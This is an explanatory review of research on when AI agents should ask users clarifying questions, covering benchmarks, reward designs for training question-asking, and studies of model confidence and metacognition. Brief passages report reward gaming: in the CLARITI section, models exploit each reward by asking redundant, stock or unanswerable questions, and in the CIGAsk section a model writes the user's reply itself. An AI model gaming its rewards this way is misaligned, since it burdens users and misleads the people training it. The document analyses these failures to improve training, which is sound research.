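An agent with a search engine can keep searching instead of asking the user. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, studied this choice with DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguities. Each question takes several steps, and misreading one step can make all the later ones wrong. Some ambiguities come from descriptions that fit several people or works, and others from a missing version or ranking criterion. About a quarter are factual mistakes. A simulated user gives a clue when the agent asks about the right point.

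Tao and colleagues compared what agents did at ambiguous steps and how often they then got the step right, averaged over nine models:

| What the agent did | Steps it got right |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

Asking has a large advantage, partly because the user's clue is designed to identify the right answer. The evidence that repeated searching does worse than guessing is weaker, because the average difference is under five points, one model showed the opposite, and another showed almost no difference. Agents may also search more at the harder steps, which would lower the success rate of searching. Tao and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps searching has often already found several candidates and, though unsure which is right, fails to ask. That is plausible, but the success rates alone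 can't confirm it.

When the instructions didn't mention ambiguity, even the model that asked most averaged only 0.84 questions per task, although the average task had 2.2 ambiguities. The questions were often good. Qwen3.6-Max asked about 15 in the whole test, and 95% were accurate. MiniMax-M2.7 asked far more, but only 61% of its questions led to progress. Warning the models about possible ambiguity raised their detection score (calculated like Ask-F1) from 45% to 65%, averaged over ten models, but their final accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. The ambiguities accounted for much of the difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41% of the original questions correctly and 81% of the versions without ambiguity.

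Models often detected factual mistakes more easily than unclear descriptions, probably because search results contradict a mistake. An unclear description, such as one that fits three films, produces no such conflict, and the agent can settle on the first film it finds.

### Two tests of programming requests

ClarEval and ClarifyCodeBench both remove information from programming problems, but they give very different impressions of how well models ask. ClarEval turns 750 clear problems into 2,250 requests by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing an exact term with a vague one. A script supplies the user's replies. GPT-5-Coder identified 66% of the missing conditions in its first reply and had obtained 95% by the end of the conversation.

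ClarEval also measures how many turns a model takes to obtain each missing condition. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.5 turns and Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4. The average excludes conditions the model never obtains, so a model that asks one easy question and misses everything else would look very efficient.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. In each of up to six rounds, the model could ask one question or write the program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, although the problems had an average of 1.6 missing details. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both in only 8% of cases. For every model, the share of correct programs was 8 to 20 percentage points lower than with the complete instructions.

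Their main score rewards a model for asking the necessary questions early. A necessary question counts for 1 in the first round, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third, and the total is divided by the best total possible in the number of rounds the model used. So a model that asks one of three necessary questions in the first round and then stops gets full marks. Although this flaw can inflate scores, no model scored above 0.30 out of 1. A separate score penalises models for stopping too soon or too late.

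The two tests give different results even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 63% of the missing conditions in its first reply on ClarEval, but asked almost no questions on ClarifyCodeBench. The kind of information missing probably explains much of the difference. Some ClarEval requests don't state their purpose at all, which is hard to overlook, while ClarifyCodeBench may remove only the tie-breaking rule from a page of otherwise complete instructions.

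### Where the results agree and differ

In most of these tests, models ask too few questions more often than too many. The exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro on database tasks, asked many questions that didn't address the missing information. QuestBench, HiL-Bench and ClarifyCodeBench also show that a model can be good at solving complete problems but poor at finding out what an incomplete one lacks. However, most of the published scores are for models from 2025 and early 2026, and HiL-Bench shows how quickly such scores can go out of date.

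The quality of the questions differed between the tests. On DiscoBench, the share of accurate questions ranged from 79% to 95% across models when the instructions didn't mention ambiguity, while on HiL-Bench only 25% to 69% of questions were relevant. A DiscoBench agent that finds three matching films can ask which one the user means. HiL-Bench requires the agent to ask about one particular missing detail and rejects broader questions.

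The studies also differ on whether more reasoning helps. Fang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with extended reasoning (0.24) than without it (0.29). Tao and colleagues report that more reasoning improved performance on DiscoBench. Neither result is conclusive, because the first comes from a single model and the second may reflect better searching.

### What planted gaps and scripted replies leave out

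Researchers who plant the gaps know exactly what a model should ask, but they also ensure that it always needs to ask something. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent recognises a complete request. NoisyToolBench has the same limitation. DiscoBench is better here because it includes clear steps and counts needless questions about them.

HiL-Bench also excludes any gap that a sensible default would fill. Many gaps in ordinary work are of that kind, and asking about them has little value. A score of 38% or 80% therefore measures how an agent does when every guess is likely to fail, and can't be used to predict how often it will go wrong on everyday requests.

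The simulated user also makes mistakes. In a comparison with human judgments, HiL-Bench's judge accepted 91% of the relevant questions. At that rate, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps gets all four answers only 69% of the time (0.91⁴). The agent can rephrase a rejected question and has three attempts at the task, which reduces the problem, but judge errors may still cause some of the best models' failures. The judge also answers only one gap per question, so an agent gains nothing by combining three related points in one message, as a considerate colleague might.

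If a question isn't on the list, ClarifyCodeBench takes a riskier approach and tells the model that there is no ambiguity on that point. When the annotators have missed a real ambiguity, this reply is false and may lead the model to stop asking.

HiL-Bench rewards an agent for challenging a contradiction, and DiscoBench for challenging a factual mistake, but only where annotators planted one. Suppose an agent working on a school database asks whether test scores are the right measure, because the user seems to want to know which schools need more money. The user might find this the most useful question in the exchange. In HiL-Bench, the agent would receive the reply "irrelevant question" and its precision would drop.

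## Experiments in training models to ask

The benefit of a clarifying question comes only with the later answer, so training that scores each reply separately does not reward the model for asking. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually scores replies this way, is associated with fewer follow-up questions.

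This is an example of the credit problem. When a reward comes at the end of a series of actions, the training method has to estimate how much each action contributed to it. A score for the whole conversation reflects the benefit of asking, but doesn't show which question produced it. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has a model attempt the same task several times and then makes everything it wrote in the better attempts more likely. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that if an attempt contains one useful question and one redundant one, GRPO gives both the same credit.

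### Scoring what follows the question

Four methods from 2024 and 2025 deal with the delay by simulating the rest of the conversation.

STaR-GATE uses three models. The Questioner, which has 7 billion parameters, receives an everyday task, such as choosing a wine to go with steak. It questions the Roleplayer, which plays a person with a particular background. GPT-4 is given that background and writes an ideal response. The Questioner holds ten conversations for each pairing of task and person. The method keeps the conversation that makes the ideal response most probable, then trains the Questioner on all the conversations it kept. After two rounds, the trained model's responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

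Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, and Andukuri and colleagues warn that such a model may end up only asking questions. They prevented this by also training it on its own earlier responses. When they used GPT-4's ideal responses instead, the model began to make things up, perhaps because those responses relied on personal details that had not come up in the conversation. The method also doesn't teach a model when to stop asking, because the program sets the length of each conversation at random.

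Zhang and colleagues simulate several users who type the same question but mean different things. They score a reply by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question has two readings, a direct answer satisfies one of two users and scores 0.5, while a good clarifying question can satisfy both and score 1. If the question has only one reading, both replies can score 1, and they prefer the direct answer.

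The tie rule stops the model from asking questions that gain nothing, but a question that helps one user in twenty still beats a direct answer, even though the other nineteen have to reply for no benefit. Compared with training on single replies, the method raised the match between the model's answers and users' intended answers by 4% to 5%. It also made decisions about when to ask 3% more accurate.

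*Learning to Clarify* (2024) introduces ACT, which needs training data that labels each turn "ask" or "answer". If the model answers when it should have asked, or the reverse, its reply becomes a negative example. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers. The outcome determines whether the whole exchange becomes a positive or negative example.

*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a more general method that applies to any reply, whether or not it is a question. The method simulates ways the conversation could continue after the reply, scores them against the user's goal, and rewards the reply accordingly.

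### A reward for each useful question

HiL-Bench makes a more direct solution possible, because annotators planted the gaps and the software can tell at once whether a question addresses one of them. Elfeki and colleagues used this to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and held back 30 tasks of each kind for testing. The reward for each attempt was:

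reward = 0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × useless questions + gaps found / gaps in the task

A question about a gap the agent has already resolved counts as useless, so the agent can't earn more reward by repeating itself. The last term, the final coverage reward, is 1 if the agent finds every gap.

On the held-out tasks, both versions found more of the gaps and passed more tasks, and a larger share of their questions was relevant. The reward did not count task completion, so the higher pass rate came from asking better questions. Each version also improved on the other kind of task, though by less.

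Elfeki and colleagues designed the reward as a proxy for Ask-F1, which is hard to train on directly because it gives only one number at the end. But the two can rank agents differently. Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that finds all four but also asks ten useless questions earns a reward of 1.2 − 1.0 + 1 = 1.2. An agent that finds two and asks nothing useless earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The first agent gets the higher reward, even though its Ask-F1 is 44% and the second agent's is 67%.

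The reward therefore allows a good deal of needless asking. When a task has four gaps, a useful question adds 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage, and a useless one subtracts 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance that a question addresses a gap is above about 15% (0.1/0.65). This may suit HiL-Bench, where guessing nearly always fails, but a person at work might not want to answer six questions when only one matters.

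Training could also produce the opposite failure, a model that never asks. Never asking scores 0, while a single useless question scores −0.1, so a model that seldom found a gap early in training could learn to stay silent. Elfeki and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving no coverage reward to an agent that finds no gaps, but the rule changes nothing because coverage is already zero in that case. The model presumably kept asking because it found enough gaps for questions to increase its reward.

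### Measuring how much the reply helped

Most training data doesn't come with a list of planted gaps. Li and colleagues, whose prompts for Qwen2.5-7B made it ask more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones, also trained that model with a method they call CIGAsk. It needs only the right answer to each question and a label that marks the question as ambiguous or clear. The reward for a clarifying question depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer:

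gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without the reply)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.2 without the user's reply and 0.8 with it. The gain is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 using natural logarithms, and CIGAsk multiplies it by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.42. If the model asks for "more context" and the user just repeats the request, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero. CIGAsk therefore gives each question its own credit, which GRPO alone does not do.

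This reward can't teach a model to start asking, because an attempt without a question has no gain to measure. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus at the end of each conversation:

| | The model asked | The model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

They tested the method on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The scores below measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1. The second column covers only the conversations in which the model asked something.

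| Version | Answer score | Score after asking | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 0.58 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Full method | 0.80 | 0.77 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the reward for gain | 0.74 | 0.70 | 76% | 17% |
| Without the bonus | 0.74 | 0.73 | 17% | 4% |
| Without either | 0.68 | 0.66 | 9% | 4% |
| Gain measured by the model in training | 0.61 | 0.36 | 23% | 10% |
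| Weaker simulated user | 0.68 | 0.54 | 46% | 13% |

Without the bonus, the model nearly stopped asking questions. Those it did ask failed about twice as often, sometimes because the model wrote the user's reply itself.

With the bonus, the model asked too often. About 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. At that rate, about six in ten of the full method's clarifying questions were about clear requests. The bonus may be part of the cause, because the model earns 0 instead of +0.3 for not asking about a clear request. If the model gives a request probability *a* of being ambiguous, the expected bonus is 0.3 × (2*a* − 1) for asking and −0.3 × *a* for not asking. Asking is then better whenever *a* is above one third, and the reward for gain lowers that threshold further. But Gemma-2-9B, another small model trained with the same method, asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only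 3% of clear ones. The amount of needless asking therefore depends heavily on the model, though each model in the study was trained only once.

The full method measures the gain using probabilities from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. When Li and colleagues used the model in training instead, the measure shifted as the model changed, and both its answers and its questions got much worse.

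Training also depends on the model that simulates the user. Li and colleagues normally used GPT-4o, and a model with 7 billion parameters worked almost as well. A model with 3 billion parameters often gave false replies. In a check of eight cases, only one of its replies matched the user's real intention. A good question followed by a false reply earns little or no reward, so the model trained with this simulator learned to ask less.

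CIGAsk also requires a label for every question, which is expensive outside existing datasets. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) generates the labels automatically. Several language models answer the same request, and CLAIM groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. High entropy suggests that the request needs clarification. Another model independently judges whether the request is missing anything, and a further model settles disagreements. To choose a question, CLAIM simulates a reply to each candidate and picks the question whose reply makes the models' answers agree most.

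This replaces the annotators' opinions with a signal that has its own errors. Models may disagree because some lack a fact, which a user can't supply, and they may agree because they all assume the same wrong reading. The second judge could catch some of these cases, but it is also a language model and may make the same mistakes.

### Separating the decision from the wording

A model can write good questions and still ask them at the wrong time. Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared four ways of training Qwen2.5-7B to play their shopping game, one of which trained only the decision to ask.

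- Imitation copies a program that knows which item the customer means and always asks about the attribute that best narrows the list.
- GRPO starts from the imitation model, plays each game four times and compares the total rewards.
- ArCHer also starts from the imitation model, but trains a second component, called a critic, to estimate the value of each turn.
- BACE, their own method, leaves the imitation model unchanged. At each turn that model writes one question and one answer, and a small added component learns from the game's rewards which of the two to use.

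The results are for 2,483 test games, and those for the last three methods are averages over five training runs. The last two columns show how often the model asked exactly as many questions as the program would and then named the right item.

| Method | Accuracy | Questions per game | Average reward | Right number and right item, two questions needed | Right number and right item, three or more needed |
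|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Imitation | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0.926 | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 97.9% | 0.40 | 0.918 | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Reinforcement learning made the imitation model slightly worse in two of three cases. Models trained with either GRPO or ArCHer tended to answer one question too early. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions partway through training, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the games that needed more. Early answering is expected when a training method can't credit the reward to individual questions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ArCHer's critic values each turn separately and the same weakness appeared there.

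GRPO may have failed more completely on a separate set of 960 development games. On average, it asked no question in 20% of the ambiguous games, and the spread between runs is exactly what would result if one run never asked and the other four always did. No run behaved like that on the test games, which is hard to explain if both sets of results come from the same trained models.

BACE's advantage over imitation is very small, only 0.002 in average reward. It is clearest in games that needed three or more questions, but there were only 48 of them. More interestingly, the added component learned a rule that it followed in over 99% of its decisions, which was to ask while more than one item remained possible. A programmer could have written that rule in a line of code, since BACE already keeps track of the remaining items. Still, the experiment shows that a component can learn the rule from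 rewards alone, without a program that demonstrates the right decision in every position.

Even this simple decision was unstable in shorter runs. In one, the component asked in none of the ambiguous positions after the third round of training, in 84% after the fifth and in none again after the sixth. The estimated values of asking and answering had drifted so close together that a slight shift in them was enough to start or stop the asking abruptly.

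Imitation did far better here than in the CIGAsk experiment, where it produced a model that never asked. The amount of data probably matters, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy used over 54,000 examples, each labelled with the right decision, while Li and colleagues used about 1,300 conversations. The one-item lists in the shopping game also make it easy to decide whether to ask at all. After training on 150 games, the model was already very good at that decision, but in games that needed several questions it was right only a third of the time. Training on all the real and artificial games raised that figure to 88%.

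### Users who run out of patience

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe an image that a user has in mind, a task with no single right answer. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user and then wrote a full description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that the description recovered.

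The reward covers the whole conversation, so individual questions again get no separate credit. To reduce noise, the method compares 32 conversations about the same request. Easily guessed details appear in most of them and barely affect the comparison, so the training mainly rewards better questions.

One version of Qwen3-8B practised with a patient user who answered as many questions as there were hidden details. The other practised with an impatient user who could stop at any point, and the model could not predict when. The table shows the share of hidden details each version recovered on 78 new images when the program fixed the number of questions.

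| Model | No questions | Patient simulated user | Impatient simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% | – |
| Trained with the patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with the impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

Training nearly tripled the recovery of hidden details, and the first column shows that the models had not simply become better at guessing. Practice with an impatient user brought no clear benefit, even when the test user was also impatient. Pranav M R and colleagues had expected this practice to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first. The reward may have prevented this, because it counted every hidden detail equally, whether it was the colour of a button or the subject of the picture.

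When the models could decide when to stop asking, they asked too few questions, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on average. They had always trained with a fixed number of questions, so they had never practised deciding when to stop.

Their questions also became 22 to 37 words longer. The experiment limited the number of questions but not their length, so a model could gain by putting more into each one. A program that counts only questions would not measure this extra work for the user.

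To find out whether the training worked only on the simulator, the team ran a study with 76 people. Each person looked at an image, described it, and answered as many of the model's questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this three times with the untrained model and three times with the one trained with the patient user.

| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
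| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between the generated image and the original | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions, spent less time and got images closer to the original, although they read and wrote more. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned how the simulator behaves. But the gains in similarity are small in absolute terms, and nobody measured whether people preferred the new images. The participants also had the target image in front of them, while someone commissioning a picture may not yet know what they want. Because the model asked at every turn until the person stopped, the study tested what it asked but not whether it could judge when to ask.

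### Rewarding the features of a good question

In software work, simulating the rest of the task can be impractical. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask about incomplete bug reports before a separate coding agent tries to fix the bug. Each attempt can take the agent up to 30 steps, so it wasn't feasible to run it for every set of questions during training. Instead, they rewarded four features of the questions.

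The first two criteria are that a question does not ask for something the report already states and is not so generic that it would suit any report. The third is that the full version of the report contains the answer, so a user could probably supply it. The fourth is that the question asks for a type of information that helps agents succeed. To estimate which types help, the researchers removed different types of information from 700 reports. Error messages seemed to matter most, though the differences between types were uncertain.

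On 250 test reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without clarification and 41.6% with the full report. It fixed 36.8% when CLARITI asked the questions and 35.6% when GPT-5 did, a difference of three bugs. But CLARITI asked fewer questions, 3.0 per report compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also describe how a model can exploit each reward if the others are missing. A reward for answerable questions encourages the model to ask about things the report already states, because those questions are easy to answer. For example, the model might ask for the exit code after being told that a build fails with exit code 1. Penalising such repetition leads it to ask stock questions about software versions, which are rarely useful but avoid the penalty because they are rarely redundant. Penalising stock questions leads it to ask specific questions about the program's inner workings,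 which a user can't answer. When the team removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above its rate with no questions.

Even with all four rewards, only 37% of CLARITI's questions asked for missing information that the full report contained, about the same as for GPT-5. Real users might know things that the report doesn't mention, so the share of questions they can answer could be higher.

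### Whether transfer shows a general skill

Elfeki and colleagues consider the transfer between database and coding tasks their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill. They think it learned to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone, rather than learning rules for one kind of task.

The test is small for such a broad conclusion. With 30 tasks, a measured pass rate of 20% would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 37%. The figures for gaps are more precise, since the 30 tasks contain more than 100 gaps. The improvement in both directions also makes it less likely that the results are due to chance alone.

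The similarity of the tasks is a bigger problem. HiL-Bench's database and coding tasks involve different work, but they share the same tool for asking, the same simulated person and the same criteria for planting gaps. Every task has at least three gaps, so a model that had learned to ask several questions before submitting anything would find more gaps in both domains. That habit alone would not explain why a larger share of the trained model's questions was relevant. But the model may also have learned to ask the kind of question the simulated person accepts, a narrow one about a single detail, which would help in both domains too.

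HiL-Bench rejects questions about anything but the planted gaps, so training on it could even discourage an agent from questioning the user's goal. The other methods also fix the right answer or the hidden details before the conversation starts, so they cannot reward a question that leads the user to want something different.

Li and colleagues use "transfer" in a weaker sense. They applied CIGAsk to two other sets of questions and got good results, but trained a new model on each set. This shows that the method works on more than one kind of data, but not that a model trained on financial tables can recognise ambiguity elsewhere.

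Li and colleagues also tested the trained model on two sets of trivia questions without further training. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the first set and 9.4% of the second, NQ-Open, and its direct answers were as good as before. They take the low rates as a sign that it doesn't ask too much. But the AmbigQA questions come from NQ-Open, and annotators found more than half of them ambiguous. The model asked some sensible clarifying questions, such as which year the user meant by "this month", but it probably answered many other ambiguous questions without asking.

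A more convincing experiment would train a model on one kind of work and test it on another. The test would use a different way of asking and a different simulated user, and it would include many requests that need no clarifying question.

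## Experiments on whether models can judge their own answers and reasoning

To decide whether to ask a clarifying question, a model needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Researchers test these estimates by having a model answer many questions, recording its confidence in each answer, and comparing that confidence with whether the answer was right. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

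A model can have calibration without sensitivity, or sensitivity without calibration. Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of questions correctly. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. Model B assigns 60% confidence to every correct answer and 50% to every wrong one. Its sensitivity is perfect, but it is poorly calibrated, because its answers at 60% are always right and its answers at 50% are always wrong.

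Model B is more useful. If the models had to ask whenever their confidence was below 95%, both would ask about everything. Lowering the threshold to 55% would make B ask only when it is wrong, but no threshold would help A.

The usual measure of sensitivity is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and Model B scores 1.

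*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) traces this research back at least to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who compared the probabilities that models gave to answers on multiple-choice tests with how often those answers were right. Later papers cite their work for the finding that large models are reasonably well calibrated on average.

### Adjusting for skill at the task

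A model's AUROC depends partly on how good it is at the task. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, explains why. Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory treats the model's evidence as a point on a scale, with a cut-off between the two answers. Evidence far from the cut-off justifies high confidence. If the model finds the task hard, most of its evidence lies near the cut-off, and it can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well even if it uses that evidence as well as possible.

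The theory measures skill at the task as d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

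Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If the model above has a meta-d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information behind the answers.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the measure to three models. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The first task used 20,000 sentences, and the others used 10,000 each.

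| Model | Task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Deleted "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Deleted "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
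| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Deleted "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

DeepSeek's AUROC falls between the first task and the third to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Its M-ratio hardly changes, so the drop reflects the harder task. The M-ratio is therefore the better measure for comparing how well models assess themselves. But with an AUROC of 0.57, DeepSeek's self-assessment is little help in deciding whether to trust one of its answers on the third task.

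Servajean and Servajean also told the models that giving one of the two answers carried a high risk. In every task, GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer, and the other two models usually did so by a smaller amount. Switching answers at random would have lowered d′, but d′ did not change significantly in 19 of 27 comparisons, so the models probably switched mostly where their evidence was weak. Under decision theory, this kind of caution is rational when mistakes have worse consequences.

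The M-ratio needs a task with two possible answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains why it doesn't suit open questions such as who voiced a character in a film. Using "right" and "wrong" as the two categories means calculating d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of results, which forces their ratio close to 1. Cacioli instead measures the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

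share = information that confidence gives about correctness / entropy of correctness

Model A would score 0 and model B would score 1. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions when confidence was measured as the average log-probability of the words in an answer. Even these modest scores are useful in practice. Llama-3-Base, which scored highest, answered 48% of all the questions correctly, but 74% of the half where it was most confident. Gemma-2, which scored lowest, rose from 63% to 80%.

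### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery tests how a model acts on its confidence. It has 524 questions in six areas, including learning invented words, understanding other people's beliefs and comparing quantities. In five of the areas, the model can keep or withdraw each answer, and Δ is again the difference in withdrawal rates between wrong and right answers.

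Eight of the 20 models had an average Δ of at least 15 percentage points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly every answer. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, got every question right in four areas but withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers.

Some of the scores are based on very few mistakes. Sonnet 4.6's Δ ranged from 8 points for invented words to 93 for comparing quantities, where it answered 97.7% of 88 questions correctly and got only two wrong. It evidently withdrew both wrong answers, along with about six right ones. Without the questions on comparing quantities, its average Δ would fall from 39 to 26.

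Cacioli also reports, on weak evidence, that more accurate models tend to monitor themselves less well. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and Δ was 0.16, close to zero. The Battery paper cites an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* as support. In that version, ranking the models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. Cacioli corrected the study in July 2026 because its automatic scorer had rejected many right answers that appeared inside longer sentences. After the correction, the inverse relation was weaker on one set of questions, and there was no relation on the other.

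The sixth area comes closest to asking for help. Before each of 72 questions, the model can answer directly for full credit, request a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a sign that it monitors its answers afterwards but doesn't regulate its choices beforehand. The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation, since a hint earns at most half credit and answering directly is therefore better whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. Sonnet 4.6 earned 91% of the available credit, and requesting hints on the questions it got wrong would have added only about four or five percentage points.

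The clearest failure came from six trick questions about invented words. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer, and bet that each one was right.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model's confidence can track its accuracy even if the model has no self-knowledge. Questions about obscure treaties look hard, for example, and a model that expresses doubt whenever a question looks hard will often be wrong on the ones it doubts. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, argue that confidence mostly measures this apparent difficulty. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge whether it can handle a particular question, in a way specific to that model and without first trying the question.

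In one study, 20 models judged, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and were separately tested on those questions. The study then compared the models in pairs. If models' judgments reflect their own abilities, a model that answers yes for a question should be more likely to get it right than one that answers no. The score for a pair runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad mathematics and 0.072 for an easier set of mathematics problems.

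Even these small positive scores don't show self-knowledge, because a weak model that always says no will score well when compared with a strong model that always says yes, although neither has judged any individual question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics set. On that set, it came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, and the reasoning models had often solved the problem while deciding whether they could.

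They also looked for a common pattern in the models' yes and no answers. On the general-knowledge questions, a single scale of apparent difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models mostly agreed on which questions were hard but differed in how hard a question had to look before they said no. Another test asked a model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used how often it said yes to predict whether it would be right. The average judgment of all the models predicted this better in six of seven cases.

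These results are good evidence that the models' yes-or-no judgments contain little information that only the model itself has. Confidence can still be useful. If every model finds a question hard, this one will probably fail too, so a shared sense of difficulty is enough to tell it to abstain. Relying on that sense is riskier when one model lacks information that others have. For example, "Book the usual room" looks easy, and it is for an assistant with access to the booking records, but an assistant without access needs to know that it lacks them.

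The test is also strict in two ways. A single yes or no is a coarse measure of confidence, and a rating from 0 to 100 might have revealed more. And Moran and Whiting don't count it as self-knowledge when a model tries the problem first. That fits their definition, but an assistant can attempt a task before deciding whether to ask a question.

### Delegation games

Liu and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how much metacognition models have, and cite Ackerman's study among those that find some. Ackerman tests models through the choices they make, without asking about their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's record on earlier questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many right as possible between them. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass its teammate the questions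 it would get wrong.

Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions and could therefore check whether models kept the ones they had answered correctly. Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and, in one set of questions, human ratings of difficulty, to rule out choices based on how hard a question looks. For some models, the controls also included the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

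Many of the models, which date from 2024 to August 2025, still showed a significant but weak relation between having been right before and choosing to answer. The highest partial correlation was 0.3. It rose to nearly 0.5 when Ackerman used the spread of a model's answer probabilities instead of whether it had been right. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly ever passed a question on, even to a teammate with a perfect record, so their choices may understate how well they can predict whether they will be right.

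In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice or short-answer question was wrong, without being shown that answer, and is asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said. In comparison runs, it is told only that the earlier answer was lost. The models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at most about half as much as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, the other explanations Ackerman tested, such as random guessing, could not account for the result.

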